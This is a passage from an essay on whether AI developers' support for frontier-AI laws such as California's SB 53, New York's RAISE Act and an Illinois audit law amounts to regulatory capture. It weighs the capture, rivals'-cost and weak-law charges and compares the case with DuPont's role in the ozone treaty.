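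A flat cap on fines also weakens as companies grow. In *A statement from Dario Amodei on Anthropic's commitment to American AI leadership*, Amodei (2025) put Anthropic's revenue in October 2025 at a rate of $7 billion a year. In *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, Kahn (2026) reported that the rate had reached $65 billion by August 2026. At those rates, the EU's maximum fine would have risen from $210 million to nearly $2 billion, while California's stayed at $1 million.

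### The charge of regulatory capture

The economist George Stigler held that "as a rule, regulation is acquired by the industry" and serves mainly the industry's interests. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), a legal paper that quotes him, argues that this danger is greater where technology moves fast, regulators know less than companies, and a few firms hold most of the resources. All three are true of frontier AI.

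On 14 October 2025, David Sacks, then President Trump's AI adviser, wrote that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). He also blamed the company as "principally responsible" for a frenzy of state regulation that he said was hurting startups.

Jack Clark, the Anthropic co-founder whose post had prompted the attack, called the attack "perplexing", according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*. A week later, Amodei answered that SB 53 exempted companies with less than $500 million in revenue, and that Anthropic had proposed an early version of the exemption. He said harming startups would make no sense because tens of thousands of them were Anthropic's customers.

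The last point is weaker than it sounds, because Anthropic could want startups that buy access to Claude to succeed and still want those that train rival models to fail.

The exemption is a much better reply, because a company that wanted to burden small rivals would hardly propose to exempt them. California's penalty clause also applies only to large frontier developers, so a smaller one that trains a frontier model can't be fined under it for breaching even its light duties. According to Lawfare, startups dispute that such thresholds spare them. They might reasonably fear that a later legislature will lower the threshold, or that large developers will raise prices to cover compliance. Neither is a strong objection to a law that costs as little to comply with as SB 53.

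Sacks's other claim, that Anthropic was mainly responsible for the state bills, doesn't fit the record. The company did not play a leading part in the RAISE Act, and most of the states' AI bills had nothing to do with frontier models.

Defenders of these laws also point out that the companies with the most to gain from a barrier to entry opposed them. OpenAI, Google and Meta all fought SB 1047, and The Decoder described Anthropic as the only major AI company that openly backed SB 53. This argument was persuasive in 2025, but it is less persuasive now that OpenAI has endorsed audits in Illinois and asked California for stricter rules, as one would expect of a large company that has decided regulation suits it. If OpenAI's opposition was evidence against regulatory capture, its change of position is some evidence for it.

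Sacks repeated the charge in August 2026. Amodei replied that the effect of regulation depends on its content, and that his company tries to propose rules that slow the leading developers and help smaller ones. Sacks then warned that a regulatory agency, a "DMV for AI", would make models wait for approval and put the United States at a disadvantage to China. Kahn sided mostly with Amodei. He granted that big restaurant chains find food safety rules easier to follow than small ones do, but noted that San Francisco still has more than 3,000 restaurants.

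The comparison with restaurants is generous, because opening a restaurant doesn't take billions of dollars of computing. But the queue Sacks described would arise under licensing, which no state has adopted. Illinois's auditors don't approve anything, and New York only registers developers.

### Rivals' costs

A more precise version of the capture argument comes from the economists Steven Salop and David Scheffman, who showed in the 1980s that a company can profit from a measure that raises its own costs, such as a regulation, if its rivals' costs rise by more. *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models* (2023) applied the idea to AI and warned that safety standards could become barriers to entry, since much of the cost of compliance is fixed and large companies can spread it over more sales.

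If following a frontier law cost a hypothetical $5 million a year, that would be 0.05 percent of revenue for a developer with $10 billion in revenue and 1 percent for a company at the $500 million threshold. It would be 10 percent for a company with $50 million in revenue, which could be ruinous, but SB 53 doesn't put its main duties on companies that small.

The FRONTIER Act would cover smaller companies. It could apply to a developer with little more than $50 million in revenue if it had spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. The same $5 million would be a tenth of that company's revenue but only about 1.5 percent of its yearly spending on AI. A company that can raise $1 billion can probably pay for an audit, but startups would have stronger grounds to complain about this bill than they had in California.

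If Anthropic hoped to raise rivals' costs through SB 53, those rivals can only have been companies its own size. A developer that already has a detailed safety framework pays less to comply than one that has to write its framework from scratch, and the law stops the second from saving money by skimping on safety. Both effects give the first developer a competitive advantage, but they are also what the law's supporters wanted, so the advantage alone doesn't show whether an endorsement was self-interested or sincere.

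Bruce Yandle described something close to this in *Bootleggers and Baptists*. He recalled joining a White House council in 1976 to teach regulators economics, and being surprised that companies sometimes feared he would get rid of costly rules. He concluded that regulators were minimising their own costs rather than society's. Those included the costs of making mistakes and of enforcing complicated rules, so regulators preferred simple, uniform ones. Businesses wanted protection from competition. Sunday closing laws, for example, suited bootleggers, Baptists and officials.

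Frontier laws fit the part about officials well. An accountant could check whether a company has trained a model with more than 10^26 operations and earned $500 million, but deciding whether a release is "unreasonably" dangerous would take experts and probably a trial. Newsom and Hochul both accepted the first kind of rule and rejected the second.

According to the Cato Institute's summary, Yandle also concluded that social regulation lasts when both groups demand it. The safety groups got SB 1047 and the June RAISE Act through two legislatures largely on their own, and neither text lasted. Governors signed SB 53 and SB 315, which developers also backed, without changes. The developers' reward looks different from a bootlegger's, though. They gained little protection from new competitors, but some assurance that existing ones would keep their promises and, in OpenAI's case, closer agreement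 between the states' rules.

### The charge that endorsers kept the laws weak

Critics can also make the opposite accusation, that the companies that embraced regulation made sure it would require little of them. Researchers who study industry influence take this at least as seriously as the idea of barriers to entry. Kevin Wei and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 AI policy experts for *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?*. The experts' most common worries were about capture that left the country with no regulation, weak regulation, or rules that favoured some goals over others.

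According to *Market Concentration Implications of Foundation Models*, Google, Microsoft and others pressed the EU to regulate the businesses that build on general-purpose models instead of the companies that make them. The lobbying companies were trying to escape the AI Act, and succeeding would not have created a barrier to entry. They failed, and Articles 53 and 55 of the Act bind the model makers.

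In the American cases, the charge has to be judged clause by clause. The strongest evidence for it is Anthropic's 2024 letter, in which the company asked California not to police the contents of safety frameworks before any harm occurred. Senator Wiener largely agreed. OpenAI is open to the same charge in New York, where its lobbying helped push Hochul towards California's text and the company then endorsed the result.

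SB 53 is weaker evidence for that claim. The legislature overrode the $100 million threshold, the detail most clearly traceable to Anthropic, and nothing on record connects the company to the removal of the audits. In Illinois, Anthropic opposed the liability shield and backed a stricter bill than the one that passed. A company determined to get weak laws would have behaved differently there, though Anthropic knew that OpenAI was already on the unpopular side of the issue and that opposing the shield would do it no harm.

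It's also doubtful that stricter laws could have been enacted. Wiener gave Anthropic most of what it asked for in 2024, and Newsom vetoed the bill anyway. Refusing every request would only have made the veto more certain. An endorser can still do harm by treating a weakened bill as good enough, because the next legislature will then hear that the companies and their critics agreed on it.

The evidence that legislators rely on can weaken a law too. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) argues that industries facing regulation have often followed a "Deny and Delay Playbook", demanding more research while harm continued, and that AI companies now shape much of the research on their own products. Newsom's 2024 veto message also demanded more evidence, which delayed California's law by a year. But the experts he then appointed recommended outside assessment, which the legislature dropped,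 so in this case the research supported a stronger law than the politicians would accept.

### The California effect

The political scientist David Vogel used the name "California effect" for the way one rich state's strict rules could raise standards beyond its borders. He saw this in car emissions. California's market was so large that manufacturers built cars to its strict standards, and once they had paid for the engineering, they had less reason to resist the same standards elsewhere.

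Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* described the amendment as a move towards California's law. California, the largest market, had the weaker law, so the amendment made New York's law less strict.

The difference lies in what companies save by having one standard. A carmaker that has designed a cleaner engine saves money by selling the same car everywhere. A developer that has published a safety framework for California can send the same document to New York, so a second law adds compliance costs only where it differs from the first. Such developers want later laws to match the first one, and they will accept strict laws elsewhere only if the first law was strict and applied in a market they can't leave.

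Vogel's pattern fits Illinois better. The state added audits to the provisions it copied, and OpenAI then treated the audits as part of a common standard. A developer that has to pay for an Illinois audit from 2028 loses little if California requires the same one, and gains if a competitor has to pay as well. It is still unclear whether California will require audits too.

### DuPont and the ozone treaty

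The best-known case of an industry splitting over regulation is the phase-out of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), chemicals once common in refrigerators and spray cans. *There's Money in the Air* (Maxwell and Briscoe, 1997) traces how DuPont, which had more than half of American CFC production capacity and nearly a quarter of the world's, came to support a treaty restricting its own product.

DuPont at first resisted limits on CFCs. After two chemists proposed in 1974 that the chemicals could destroy the ozone layer, the company helped pay for research and urged Congress to wait two or three years for the results. It promised to stop production if credible research showed a serious danger. Customers and regulators acted without waiting. US producers lost an estimated 20 percent of the world market because of the American restrictions on spray cans, while European rivals went on selling.

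In 1985 British scientists reported the hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. DuPont's analysis the next year found that growing CFC production would cause significant damage, and its managers thought strict American rules were coming. They also saw a chance to profit. CFCs had become a low-margin commodity, whereas the substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much and only a few companies had the skill to make them. No customer would pay that price while CFCs were on sale, so the substitutes would sell only if governments restricted CFCs. DuPont came out in favor of international limits in September 1986.

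DuPont wanted modest controls on CFCs. It preferred a transition of 20 to 30 years to the 10 that the US Environmental Protection Agency favoured, and it supported the Montreal Protocol of 1987, which was to halve CFC production by 2000, over stricter domestic rules. At this stage the treaty, like SB 53, was a compromise that the leading company could accept. Both charges against the AI companies would have been fair against DuPont, because it favoured a weak rule that helped big producers at the expense of small ones, especially in developing countries.

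But the treaty grew stronger after new measurements in 1987 and 1988 tied the ozone hole to chlorine and found ozone losses over the northern hemisphere as well. DuPont announced within days that it would stop making CFCs. Governments agreed in London in 1990 to end production by 2000, and the United States later moved its own deadline up to the end of 1995. DuPont had helped start these controls, but Congress taxed the windfall profits that scarcity would have brought the producers and limited some of the substitutes the company had been counting on.

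Maxwell and Briscoe concluded that regulators should look for industries whose members stand to gain unequally from a rule, and build coalitions of "the green and the greedy". The AI companies are divided, but DuPont had a profitable new product to sell once the old one was illegal, and no AI developer earns anything comparable by publishing a safety framework or paying an auditor. A company that gains so little from the rules can more easily stop supporting them when they become expensive.

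The ozone treaty grew stronger mainly because the evidence did. Outside events did much less to strengthen the laws in the AI cases. Most of the events in the table were political moves, such as an executive order, a letter from the White House or a rival state's new law. Only the Hugging Face break-in of July 2026 resembles the ozone measurements, and it came too late to affect the Illinois act. It led OpenAI to ask California for more, but the legislature adjourned ten days later without acting on the request.

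A large company can support legal liability for harm against its own industry's wishes. DuPont did so in 1980, when it broke with the chemical industry's trade association to endorse a version of the Superfund law, which made companies pay to clean up abandoned waste sites. Among AI developers, Anthropic came closest in 2024, when it proposed that a developer with a poor framework should share the liability for a catastrophe. No state has taken up that proposal since the veto, and Anthropic didn't make it a condition of supporting SB 53.
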